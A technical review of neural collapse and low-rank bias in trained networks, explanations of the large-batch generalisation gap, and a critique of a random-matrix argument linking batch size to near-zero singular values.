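In classification, the number of classes is a natural target for the rank. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers from three architecture families on seven datasets. They trained each network for 300 or 350 epochs, continuing long after it classified nearly all the training images correctly, and tracked the last hidden layer's activations for those images.

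During training, the activations of images in the same class gathered closer and closer to the class average. After subtracting the overall mean, the class averages became equally long and equally far apart. The rows of the last weight matrix came to point in the same directions as these averages, and the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

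After the overall mean is subtracted, the averages of $K$ classes sum to zero, so they span only $K-1$ dimensions. At complete collapse, the averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. The averages of ten classes span nine dimensions, and the cosine between any two of them is −1/9. The centred activation matrix of a class-balanced batch then has nine equal singular values and the rest are zero, so its rank, effective rank and stable rank are all 9.

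Neural collapse affects any count of near-zero singular values. If a layer has 512 units and the evaluation batch has 512 training images from ten classes, complete collapse would make at least 502 of the 512 singular values zero, even without subtracting the mean. Real networks only approach this limit, but a high count in the last hidden layer can result from the network having already sorted the images into classes.

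Collapsed activations also lead to low-rank weights if training uses weight decay. The gradient of a weight matrix for one example has rank one. If all the examples reach a layer as only $K$ distinct vectors, one for each class, their combined gradient has rank at most $K$. At the end of training, weight decay balances this gradient, so the weight matrix is proportional to it and also has rank at most $K$. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove an approximate version for activations that are only partly clustered. The distance from the weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank $K$ or less is at most proportional to the variation within clusters divided by the strength of weight decay.

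### Do deeper layers prefer an even lower rank?

Researchers have found similar clustering in earlier layers, where it is called deep neural collapse, but they disagree about whether it is the best arrangement there. Much of the theory uses the unconstrained features model, which treats the activations entering the last few layers as free variables, assuming the earlier layers can produce whatever is needed. In this model, neural collapse gives the lowest loss when there is a single weight matrix.

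Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that deep neural collapse stops being optimal with more layers. In their setting, deep neural collapse means that each layer has $K$ perpendicular class averages, with rank $K$. They used ReLU layers without constant terms, a squared-error loss, and a penalty on the free activations and every weight matrix, and constructed an alternative of much lower rank.

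For ten classes, the construction gives each class a different one of the ten pairs of distinct numbers from 1 to 5. In the intermediate layers, each unit corresponds to one of the five numbers and responds to the four classes whose pairs contain it. The ten class averages then have rank 5. In the last hidden layer, each unit has its own pair. Before ReLU, its output (up to scale) is 2 for classes that share no number with its pair, 0 for classes that share one and −2 for the class with the same pair. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which raises the rank from 5 to 10, and the last weight matrix can then separate all the classes.

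Carrying five directions through the intermediate layers takes less weight than carrying ten. This low-rank construction has a lower loss than deep neural collapse when there are at least four weight matrices and at least six classes, or three weight matrices and at least ten classes. Its rank grows roughly as $\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Activations from the same class still coincide in the last hidden layer of any optimal solution, so optimal solutions can differ from deep neural collapse there only in how the class averages are arranged.

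Experiments with ten classes support this to varying degrees. Súkeník and colleagues attached fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 image network and computed the rank of each layer's matrix of class averages, which has one column per class regardless of the evaluation batch size. When they penalised only the added layers and the activations entering them, the ranks on CIFAR-10 were 5 or 6. With standard weight decay on the whole network, the rank of the middle added layer was 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result needed a weight decay of 0.08, 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on the same images. With weak weight decay or wide layers, training often ended at the higher rank.

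Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the theory to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They proved that the number of non-negligible singular values in the best solutions stays below a fixed bound as depth grows. They argue that deep neural collapse appears often because it is more common than other solutions in the loss landscape.

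Both of these studies attribute the low-rank bias to weight decay. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, removed weight decay and found that depth alone is enough to produce the bias. Their model is linear, with cross-entropy loss, so the weights keep growing and the network lowers its loss by making its scores as large as possible. Suppose each matrix has $r$ equal singular values and a sum of squares of 1. The product of $L$ weight matrices and the matrix of free activations then has an overall size of $r^{-L/2}$. With ten classes and four weight matrices, neural collapse ($r = 9$) gives 0.012, while a rank-2 arrangement gives 0.25. The lower-rank scores are about 20 times larger for the same sum of squares.

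Garrod and colleagues' account of early training returns to the growth equation of Arora and colleagues. Near the start, each singular value of the score matrix grows at a rate that depends on the same power of its size, with the free activations counted as one more layer. With more than one weight matrix, larger singular values grow faster even relative to their size, so small initial differences lead to a low-rank solution. Width counteracts this because, in very wide networks with random starting weights, all the directions that neural collapse needs begin to grow at nearly the same speed. Training can then settle into neural collapse, which remains a stable solution. When Garrod and colleagues added ReLU layers to ResNet-20 networks, the effective rank of the average scores per class fell as the number of added layers increased, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose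 with width.

Skip connections can reverse the conclusion. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the best solutions for these architectures come closer to neural collapse in the last layer as depth grows. In a plain network, every direction carried through a layer adds to the weight penalty, but a skip connection carries all directions without adding to it. If $L$ blocks with one weight matrix each must together change the activations by a fixed amount, each needs weights of size about $1/L$, and the sum of their squares is only about $1/L$. In very deep networks, almost the whole penalty therefore falls on the last weight matrix, as in the simple model where neural collapse is optimal. If each block has two weight matrices, both must be of size about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the total penalty no longer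 vanishes with depth, so the theorem for such blocks requires weight decay to shrink as depth grows.

The two results by Súkeník and colleagues are compatible because strong weight decay favours a rank below the number of classes in plain layers, but not necessarily in residual networks. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be one reason Papyan and colleagues saw neural collapse so consistently, since most of the networks in that study had them.

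### Trained low rank and random collapse

A random deep network loses directions regardless of the task, so it is as likely to lose the difference between a cat and a truck as the difference between two cats. Training uses the labels to strengthen the directions that reduce the loss. In neural collapse, it also removes the variation within classes while keeping the classes apart. Training can still fail to grow a direction that the task needs, as happened in the deep networks that could not fit high-rank maps.

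Rank alone does not show whether a network has learned anything about the labels. In a two-class problem, complete neural collapse leaves the features varying along a single direction once their mean is subtracted. The very deep networks that weight decay favours have a hidden layer of almost rank one, but they still fit the training data. An untrained network can have the same stable rank and carry almost no information about the labels.

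A better test is the ratio of within-class to between-class variation, which Súkeník and colleagues use to track collapse. This ratio falls to zero under neural collapse but stays high in a random network whose rank has collapsed.

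## Why do networks trained with large batches do worse on new data?

Before anyone suggested that rank plays a part, researchers had attributed the large-batch generalisation gap to the shape of the loss around the final weights, the number of updates or the noise in the gradient. Batch size affects all three at once, which makes the explanations hard to separate.

### Sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues attributed the worse performance to sharp minima, which are weight settings where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change a little. Around a flat minimum, the loss stays low over a wide region. The loss surface for test data differs slightly from the one for training data, and a small shift in the surface raises the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

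Keskar and colleagues trained six networks, including the shallow CIFAR-100 network described earlier, with both small and large batches until the loss stopped improving. The tasks covered speech, handwritten digits and small photographs. Test accuracy was lower with large batches in all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 points. To measure sharpness, the team searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. The large-batch minima were about 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. The team argues that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. In one test they started with small batches and then switched to large ones, and the large-batch training reached a flat minimum and good test accuracy only if the switch came late enough.

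Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a ReLU network's minimum can be made as sharp as one likes without changing what the network computes. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output the same. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers, both equal to 1, correctly maps the input 1 to the target 1. Raising the first weight by 0.01 gives an output of 1.01 and a squared error of 0.0001. With weights of 0.1 and 10, the network computes the same function, but raising the first weight by 0.01 gives an output of 1.1 and a squared error of 0.01. The second minimum is a hundred times as sharp in that direction, but both networks have the same test error.

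Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, replied that such minima exist but stochastic gradient descent does not seek them out. Sharpness could then still predict test error among the minima that training actually finds. The evidence for this is mixed:

- When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, one large-batch network reached 65.9% on CIFAR-100, against 63.1% for its small-batch counterpart. Its minimum was still about 20 times as sharp.
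- *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compared ResNet-20 networks trained with batches of 32 and 8,192. The largest curvature of the loss was 94 for the small batch and 613 for the large one, and the train-test difference in loss was 0.229 and 0.399. Among 20 runs at a single batch size, however, the two quantities were uncorrelated, although so few runs could miss a weak correlation.
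- In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), flatter minima had better test accuracy when only the batch size varied, but the relationship reversed when the amount of training data varied.
- Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings in which some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks generalise badly.

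Sharpness is therefore a good marker of large-batch training but a doubtful cause of the gap.

### Too few updates

Researchers often compare batch sizes over a fixed number of epochs, which gives large batches far fewer updates. With 50,000 training images and 200 epochs, a batch size of 64 gives about 156,000 updates, and a batch size of 2,048 gives about 4,900. The large-batch network would have to train for 6,400 epochs to make as many updates as the small-batch network.

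Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large-batch networks do worse on new data because their weights are updated fewer times. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting values grew only with the logarithm of the number of updates. A random walk over a rugged landscape behaves the same way, because the walker must cross ever higher barriers to get further. If reaching a minimum of width $d$ means travelling at least a distance $d$, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with $d$. A large-batch network that stops training after a few thousand updates may not get far enough to find a wide minimum.

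"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) tested whether large batches do worse because the network makes fewer updates during training. On CIFAR-10, a 44-layer ResNet reached 92.83% accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%. Adding ghost batch normalisation, which computes the normalisation statistics over groups of 128 inputs instead of the whole batch, raised it to 90.50%. Finally, training for 32 times as many epochs, so that both networks made the same number of updates, raised it to 93.07%, slightly above the small-batch result. Four of the five other networks tested also matched or beat their small-batch versions, and the fifth fell short by 0.13 points.

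Ghost batch normalisation matters for any study of rank because, without it, large-batch and small-batch networks differ in their normalisation as well as their gradients.

Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large-batch training does not inherently make networks generalise worse. However, their remedy requires the large-batch network to process 32 times as many examples as the small-batch one. Their largest batch in these comparisons was also only about a twelfth of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the result might not extend to much larger batches.

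### Gradient noise

A gradient averaged over $B$ examples differs from the gradient over the whole training set by a random error, and the variance of that error is proportional to $1/B$. Let $g$ be the full gradient, $C$ the variance of a single example's gradient and $N$ the number of training examples. One update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta g$ on average, with a variance of $\eta^2 C/B$. An epoch has $N/B$ updates, so if the gradient changes little during the epoch, the totals are

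$$\text{average movement} = N\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,g, \qquad \text{variance} = N\left(\frac{\eta}{B}\right)^2 C.$$

Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through the ratio $\eta/B$, so multiplying $\eta$ and $B$ by the same factor should leave training almost unchanged from epoch to epoch. This is the linear scaling rule. Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule instead keeps the variance of each update, $\eta^2 C/B$, constant, which makes sense if the number of updates stays the same.

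Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio of learning rate to batch size by training four-layer ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST with batch sizes from 25 to 1,000 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1. Higher ratios gave flatter minima and better validation accuracy, and networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy whatever their batch size. Their theory predicts that flatness depends on the ratio if the gradient noise has the same structure as the curvature of the loss. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) found numerically that the predicted relationship may fail when the two structures differ.

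The linear rule also breaks down at large batch sizes. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so training becomes unstable if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda$. Once the learning rate reaches this limit, it can't be raised further to make up for the lower noise of a larger batch. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without momentum (a running average of past gradients). The best learning rate rose in proportion to batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant. Test accuracy was level up to the same point and then fell.

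Without noise, training tends to increase the curvature until it reaches a limit of about $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains why small batches settle below that limit. Noise makes the weights swing more widely along the steepest direction, which pushes them towards flatter regions. The predicted gap below $2/\eta$ is proportional to the noise variance along that direction, so it shrinks as the batch grows. Experiments on four kinds of network confirmed that the gap follows a power law in batch size.

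Smith and colleagues then separated the effect of noise from the effect of the number of updates. They trained the same Wide-ResNet for 9,765 updates at every batch size, using momentum and ghost batches of 64, and searched for the best learning rate each time.

| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
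| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Larger batches help up to a size of 2,048, because the network sees more examples in the same number of updates. At 32,768, training loss is lower than at 2,048, but test accuracy is five points lower. Neither too few updates nor a failure to fit the training data can explain this drop. Smith and colleagues attribute it to the loss of noise early in training. They tested only one family of learning-rate schedules, so a different schedule might narrow the gap.

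### Closing the gap with tuning and regularisation

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on image and text tasks, tuning the learning rate, momentum and schedule separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches necessarily give worse models, and traced much of the earlier disagreement about batch size to differences in tuning and training budgets. Small batches did better when the number of epochs was fixed, and large batches did better when the number of updates was fixed. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where they could train until accuracy stopped improving, batch size made very little difference.

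They also identified weaknesses in the original sharp-minima experiments. Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes and presumably computed batch-normalisation statistics over the full batch, which Hoffer and colleagues had shown to be harmful.

Even with good tuning, Shallue and colleagues could not get ResNet-50 to 75% accuracy on ImageNet with batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing improved accuracy by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones. This suggests that small-batch noise acts as a regulariser and that another regulariser can replace it, although stronger weight decay and added gradient noise did not.

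Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the largest possible batch, all 50,000 training images, so batch sampling added no noise. The next table shows how accuracy on held-out images improved as they changed the training recipe.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
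| Full batch, 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on gradient size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty comes from a theoretical analysis of stochastic gradient descent. With steps of finite size, training on batches behaves approximately like noiseless descent on

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla L_b(w)\rVert^2,$$

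where $L$ is the loss on all the data and $L_b$ is the loss on the $b$-th of $m$ batches. The second term is small only if the weights suit every batch separately, and not just the data as a whole. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed groups of 32 images. Adding it to ordinary small-batch training made no significant difference, as expected if small-batch training already has this bias. Injecting simple random noise into full-batch training worked much less well. One kind of noise raised accuracy from 75% to 79%, and another lowered it to 61%.

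Random batches are therefore not necessary for good test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 3,000 well-chosen updates can replace 117,000. But the penalty still relies on small groups of examples, and the recipe needs ten times as many passes through the data. This shows that the gap can be closed, but not that large batches do equally well under ordinary settings.

### Batches of a million images

The gap has been harder to close on ImageNet. In *The Limit of the Batch Size*, You, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 with batches of 819,200 images and with the whole training set of 1.28 million. Their target was 75.9%, the accuracy of a standard network trained with batches of 256 for 90 epochs. With batches of 819,200, 90 epochs allow only 141 updates, and the network reached 19% even with the best available optimiser. Training for 1,200 epochs raised this to about 70%. Accuracy barely changed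 between 3,000 and 10,000 epochs, and the best result was 71.8%. Full-batch training peaked at 71.1% within 15,000 epochs.

Yang You and colleagues took this as evidence against Hoffer and colleagues' claim that enough updates close the gap. The test is incomplete, because the standard network is trained for about 450,000 updates, and full-batch training, which makes one update per epoch, would need about as many epochs to match it. But a network trained with batches of 32,000 reached 76.7% accuracy after about 3,500 updates. Full-batch training reached a lower training loss than this network after the same number of updates, so slow optimisation was not the only problem.

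On CIFAR-10, the gap between large-batch and small-batch training depends heavily on the training recipe. The full-batch ResNet-50 of You et al. reached 92.58% accuracy after 5,000 epochs, compared with 93.9% for small batches. With the gradient penalty and limit on gradient size, the full-batch ResNet-50 of Geiping et al. reached 96.06%, compared with 95.65% for small batches. It is an open question whether the same recipe would close the gap on ImageNet.

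### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models often train on most of their text only about once, so they have less opportunity to fit the quirks of particular examples. The practical concern is then that large batches can waste data. The critical batch size is the largest size that reaches nearly the same loss as smaller batches on the same amount of text. Above it, each extra example in the batch adds little, and the model makes too few updates.

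Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size and found that it grows during training, following a similar trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They therefore started with small batches and enlarged them over time. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than in its original training run, with 43% fewer updates. Keskar and colleagues had suggested a similar schedule for image networks after their experiment with switching batch sizes.

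Developers also choose batch sizes by formula. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calculates a critical batch size of $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ tokens for a training run of $D$ tokens, and keeps its batches at least 20% smaller. The critical size is about 390,000 tokens for a run of a billion tokens, and about 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion.

*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent becomes competitive with more elaborate optimisers at very small batch sizes. It recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. It suggests this is because language models stop training far from convergence, where small batches make better use of each example. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns efficiency, from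 the optimal batch size, which gives the best final performance.

These results are mostly about efficiency, so they don't establish why image classifiers that fit their training data equally well differ on new data. For these classifiers, the evidence suggests that poor tuning and too few updates account for much of the gap at moderate batch sizes, and that the loss of small-batch regularisation accounts for much of the remaining gap at very large ones.

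### What a rank explanation would have to add

Even if larger training batches produce more near-rank loss, as Oyedotun and colleagues propose, and test error rises too, this would not show that near-rank loss causes the higher error. The other accounts already predict the rise in test error, and near-rank loss could be a by-product of fewer updates or less noise. Similarly, sharpness rises with batch size but does not reliably predict which of two networks trained with the same batch size generalises better.

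If rank collapse explains the gap, networks that lose more near-rank should do worse on test data than others with the same batch size, number of updates, learning rate and training loss. The explanation also has to account for Smith and colleagues' largest batches, which gave lower training loss but worse test accuracy. That result is hard to explain if losing near-rank harms generalisation by hampering training.

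Geiping and colleagues' networks allow a sharper test, because the plain full-batch network and the regularised one have the same batch size but differ in accuracy by 20 points. If near-rank loss causes the gap, the regularised network should have much less near-rank loss than the plain one. If both have about the same amount, near-rank loss can't explain their difference in accuracy.

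## Why might a larger batch produce more near-zero singular values?

Oyedotun and colleagues derive the link between batch size and rank from random matrix theory, treating a hidden layer's activation matrix as a matrix of random numbers. A larger batch adds columns to this matrix, and as the number of columns approaches the number of rows, the smallest singular value approaches zero. They then argue that small singular values make training unstable.

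### The argument from random matrices

Let $m$ be the width of the layer and $n$ the number of inputs, with $m \ge n$. The two results they start from appear in a survey by Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*. If the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, then nearly all the singular values of a large matrix lie between $\sqrt m - \sqrt n$ and $\sqrt m + \sqrt n$. If the entries are also Gaussian, the expected values of the smallest and largest singular values obey the same limits at any size:

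$$\sqrt m - \sqrt n \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\sigma_{\min} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\sigma_{\max} \;\le\; \sqrt m + \sqrt n.$$

At a fixed width, the lower limit shrinks as the batch grows and reaches zero when the batch size equals the layer width. Oyedotun and colleagues conclude that large batches lead to near-rank loss, which they define as singular values far below 1. They checked the trend by simulation, averaging over 100 random matrices of each size. The next table compares their averages for 2,000-row matrices to the formula's values.

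| Inputs $n$ | $\sqrt{2000} - \sqrt n$ | Simulated smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| 1,500 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.014 |

The smallest singular value also fell in matrices with 1,000 and 4,000 rows, and with uniform and lognormal entries. (Four of the lognormal averages for 4,000 rows are identical to the uniform ones, which looks like a copying error, but the trend doesn't depend on them.)

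The link to training is their third proposition. It treats a linear network as a single invertible matrix $\theta$ that must turn activations $H$ into fixed outputs $Y = \theta H$. If the activations shift slightly, by $\Delta H$, the solution has to shift by some $\Delta\theta$ to give the same outputs. Oyedotun and colleagues drop the product $\Delta\theta\,\Delta H$ as negligible and obtain

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \;\le\; \lVert\Delta H\rVert \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i},$$

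where the $\sigma_i$ are the non-zero singular values of $H$. A singular value of 0.0001 adds 10,000 to the sum, so the bound allows even a tiny shift in the activations to change the solution completely. They infer that many small singular values make the solution fluctuate during training, so that the network may never reach one of the best minima. They also use the formula for the smallest singular value to explain an earlier finding that wider networks suffer less from large batches, since a larger $m$ raises $\sqrt m - \sqrt n$.

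### More columns, same network

The random-matrix part of this argument does not depend on the weights or on how training went. The smallest singular value falls because the matrix has more columns, one for each example in the evaluation batch. Oyedotun and colleagues' procedure for measuring near-rank loss uses one symbol for both the evaluation and training batch sizes. A network trained with large batches is therefore measured on a larger matrix, which would tend to have more small singular values even if the network's weights were identical to those of one trained with small batches.

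The three-unit layer from the start shows the effect. For the inputs (2, 1) and (2, −1), its activations were (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and the singular values were 4 and 2. Adding the input (2, 0) gives a third column, (2, 2, 0), which is the average of the other two, and the singular values become about 4.9, 2 and 0. The larger batch has added a near-zero singular value, although the layer is unchanged and separates the first two inputs as well as before.

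For any matrix, random or not, adding rows one at a time never raises the smallest singular value until the matrix is square, as Dax (2022) proved in *The Smallest Singular Value Anomaly and the Condition Number Anomaly*. Swapping rows and columns gives the same result for added inputs. The proof uses the Cauchy interlacing theorem, which also implies that the existing singular values, ranked from the largest, never fall when a column is added. A larger evaluation batch therefore adds new singular values at the bottom of the list without weakening any direction that a smaller one contained.

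### Raw images without a network

Meterez and colleagues measured the rank of batches of raw images, because their theory of batch normalisation requires linearly independent inputs. They drew 100 random batches of each size from four datasets and computed the rank of the Gram matrix, which holds the inner products between every pair of images. The table gives the average ranks, along with the average cosine between images in a batch of 512.

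| Dataset | 128 images | 256 images | 512 images | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128.0 | 250.5 | 318.0 | 0.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128.0 | 238.2 | 275.4 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128.0 | 221.1 | 203.7 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 127.9 | 218.1 | 201.5 | 0.81 |

The number of missing directions is the batch size minus the rank. For CIFAR-10, it is about 0 at 128 images, 35 at 256 and 308 at 512, even with no network involved.

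On both CIFAR datasets, the measured rank is also lower at 512 images than at 256, although adding images to a batch can't lower its exact rank. The likely cause is the cut-off. Meterez and colleagues measured rank with a PyTorch function. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.matrix_rank* and the newer *torch.linalg.matrix_rank* both default to a relative cut-off, like the one Daneshmand and colleagues used, that grows in proportion to the larger dimension of the matrix. The cut-off therefore doubles when the batch doubles, while the strengths of the directions relative to the strongest one settle at values typical of the dataset, so more of them fall below the cut-off.

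Using the Gram matrix makes the rank test stricter, because it squares the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, a direction in a batch of 512 counts toward the rank only if its singular value is at least about 0.8% of the largest. CIFAR images are very similar to one another, so one shared direction has a very large singular value and many others fall below this threshold.

Oyedotun and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.0001, which avoids the drop between 256 and 512 because the number of singular values above a fixed threshold can't fall as a batch grows. The number below it can still rise, because there are more singular values in total.

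### Batches larger than the layer

The random-matrix formula requires the width to be at least the batch size. Oyedotun and colleagues state this condition but then let the batch size go to infinity, which violates it for any layer of fixed width. Once the batch size $n$ exceeds the width $m$, the roles of rows and columns swap, and the smallest singular value is about $\sqrt n - \sqrt m$, which grows with the batch. Dax proved that this reversal holds for any matrix, so the smallest singular value never falls as the batch grows beyond the width.

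The values below are for a Gaussian layer of 512 units. They come from the formula, except at the square point, where the formula gives zero. The value used there is instead the average of the limiting distribution in Rudelson and Vershynin's survey, about $0.66/\sqrt n$.

| Inputs | Smallest singular value | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| 256 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 512 | 0.03 | about 1,600 |
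| 1,024 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| 2,048 | 22.6 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 67.9 | 1.7 |

The ratio in the last column is the condition number, a standard measure of how sensitive a calculation is to small errors. It is the same for a batch of 2,048 as for a batch of 128. If this effect caused the large-batch gap, networks would do worst when the batch size matched the width and improve again at larger batch sizes. Instead, the gap usually widens steadily as the batch grows.

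The explanation for wider networks also reverses. With a batch of 2,048, widening a layer from 512 to 1,024 units lowers the smallest singular value from 22.6 to 13.3, and widening the layer to 2,048 units brings that value close to zero. The formula supports the claim that width helps only if the layer is already at least as wide as the batch.

Convolutional layers meet this condition more easily, because each image produces one number per channel at every position. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid outputs 65,536 numbers per image, far more than any batch size in these experiments. But the matrix is then so far from square that its smallest singular value would be large, about 211 by the formula for a batch of 2,048.

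### Where values below 0.0001 come from

A Gaussian matrix almost never has a singular value below 0.0001, even in the worst case. Rudelson and Vershynin give the following bound for a square Gaussian matrix:

$$P\!\left(\sigma_{\min} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\right) \le \varepsilon.$$

For a Gaussian layer with 2,000 units and 2,000 inputs, the chance that the smallest singular value is below 0.0001 is at most 0.45%. The average smallest value that Oyedotun and colleagues simulated, 0.014, is about 140 times that threshold. A Gaussian layer would therefore have a near-rank loss of zero at nearly every batch size, so the formula can't account for the many tiny values they counted in trained networks.

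Smaller activations would change this only if they were very small. For the average in the square case to fall to 0.0001, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.007. Batch normalisation, which Oyedotun and colleagues used in most of their experiments, rescales activations to a standard deviation of about 1.

The independence assumption matters more than the Gaussian one. Oyedotun and colleagues note that the large-matrix result holds for general distributions, but the survey still requires independent entries from a common distribution with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. Real activations are far from independent, because every unit in a layer responds to the same inputs. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) passed CIFAR-10 batches of different sizes through untrained networks 300 units wide and measured the stable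 rank of the first hidden layer's activations. With both ReLU and tanh, it stayed far below 300 even at large batch sizes. In a Gaussian matrix of the same width, the stable rank would be about 75 for 300 inputs and would approach 300 as the batch grew.

Tiny singular values in a real layer are therefore more likely to come from its structure, including its depth. In the linear network of width 32 described earlier, about 23 of the 32 singular values are below 0.0001 by layer 50. They would appear with an evaluation batch of 32 inputs, but few or none would appear with a batch of 8, because the layer still has about 9 directions above the threshold.

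Inactive units have a similar effect. If ReLU sets 300 units of a 512-unit layer to zero for every input, the activation matrix has a rank of at most 212. Assuming the other 212 units respond independently enough, the number of zero singular values is

- 0 for 128 inputs,
- 44 for 256 inputs,
- 300 for 512 inputs,
- 300 for 2,048 inputs.

If a layer has $r$ directions above the threshold, the number of near-zero singular values is roughly the smaller of the width and the batch size, minus $r$, or zero if the batch is smaller than $r$. Once the batch size exceeds $r$, this number rises by about one with each extra input until the batch size reaches the width, then levels off. Only $r$ depends on what the network has learned, so two networks with the same $r$ can appear to have very different degrees of rank collapse when measured on batches of different sizes.

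Similar inputs can also produce near-zero singular values, though these more often arise because one input's activations are almost a weighted sum of many others'. Two activation vectors of length one with cosine $c$ have singular values $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, so the smaller one falls below 0.0001 only if $c$ is within 0.00000001 of 1. If the batch is no larger than the layer, one such pair is enough to bring the batch's smallest singular value below this threshold. A batch of 128 has about 8,000 pairs and a batch of 2,048 has about 2.1 million, so large batches are much more likely to contain near-duplicates.

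### Do small singular values make training unstable?

Each training update processes a matrix with one column per input in the training batch, so larger training batches can produce more small singular values during training, regardless of the evaluation batch used later. Whether this does harm depends on the third proposition, which gives only an upper limit on how far the solution can move.

How far the solution moves depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose $\theta$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and the activations have singular values 1 and 0.0001. A shift of size 0.0001 along the strong direction changes the solution by about 0.01%. The same shift along the weak direction doubles that component of the activations, so the solution halves in that direction. The bound allows a change of about 100% in both cases. This is twice the actual change even in the second case, because the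 term that Oyedotun and colleagues drop is not negligible when the shift is as large as the singular value.

The sum over singular values also exaggerates the effect of having many small ones. If a matrix has 100 singular values of 0.1, their reciprocals sum to 1,000. A bound in the spectral norm, which measures the greatest stretch a matrix can produce, needs only the reciprocal of the smallest singular value, which is 10. The claim that each additional small singular value adds to the damage therefore rests on a loose bound. The proof also requires $\theta$ to be invertible, but a classifier's map is not, since it turns thousands of pixel values into ten or a hundred scores.

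A more basic problem is that gradient descent doesn't re-solve $Y = \theta H$ whenever the activations change. It takes small steps, and weak directions make training slow rather than erratic, as in the partly collapsed networks discussed earlier. A shift in the activations may drastically change the ideal weights for a weak direction, but gradient descent will barely move towards them. Near-rank loss could still hamper training, since slow learning could raise the training loss, but the mechanism would be different from the one in the proposition.

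### What happens in least squares

The closest well-understood case is least squares, which finds the linear map that best fits a set of observations. The number of observations corresponds to the batch size, and the conditioning of the data matrix matters a great deal. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, point out that random matrices are worst conditioned when they are square, and that having either more or fewer observations than variables improves the conditioning.

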